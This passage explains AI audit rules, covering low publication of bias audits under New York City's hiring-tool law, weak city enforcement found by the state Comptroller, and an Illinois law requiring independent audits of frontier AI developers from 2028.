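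For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it gives employers wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have chosen not to publish, so little can be concluded from the 18 reports about hiring tools in general.

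Enforcement has also been weak. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Illinois has gone further with AI developers. A law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement begins in 2028, so there is no evidence yet on whether it makes anyone safer. Only a few companies build such models, which should make a missing audit easier to spot than it is among New York's many employers. The public will find it harder to tell whether an auditor saw enough, especially if companies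 can redact as much as Anthropic did in November.
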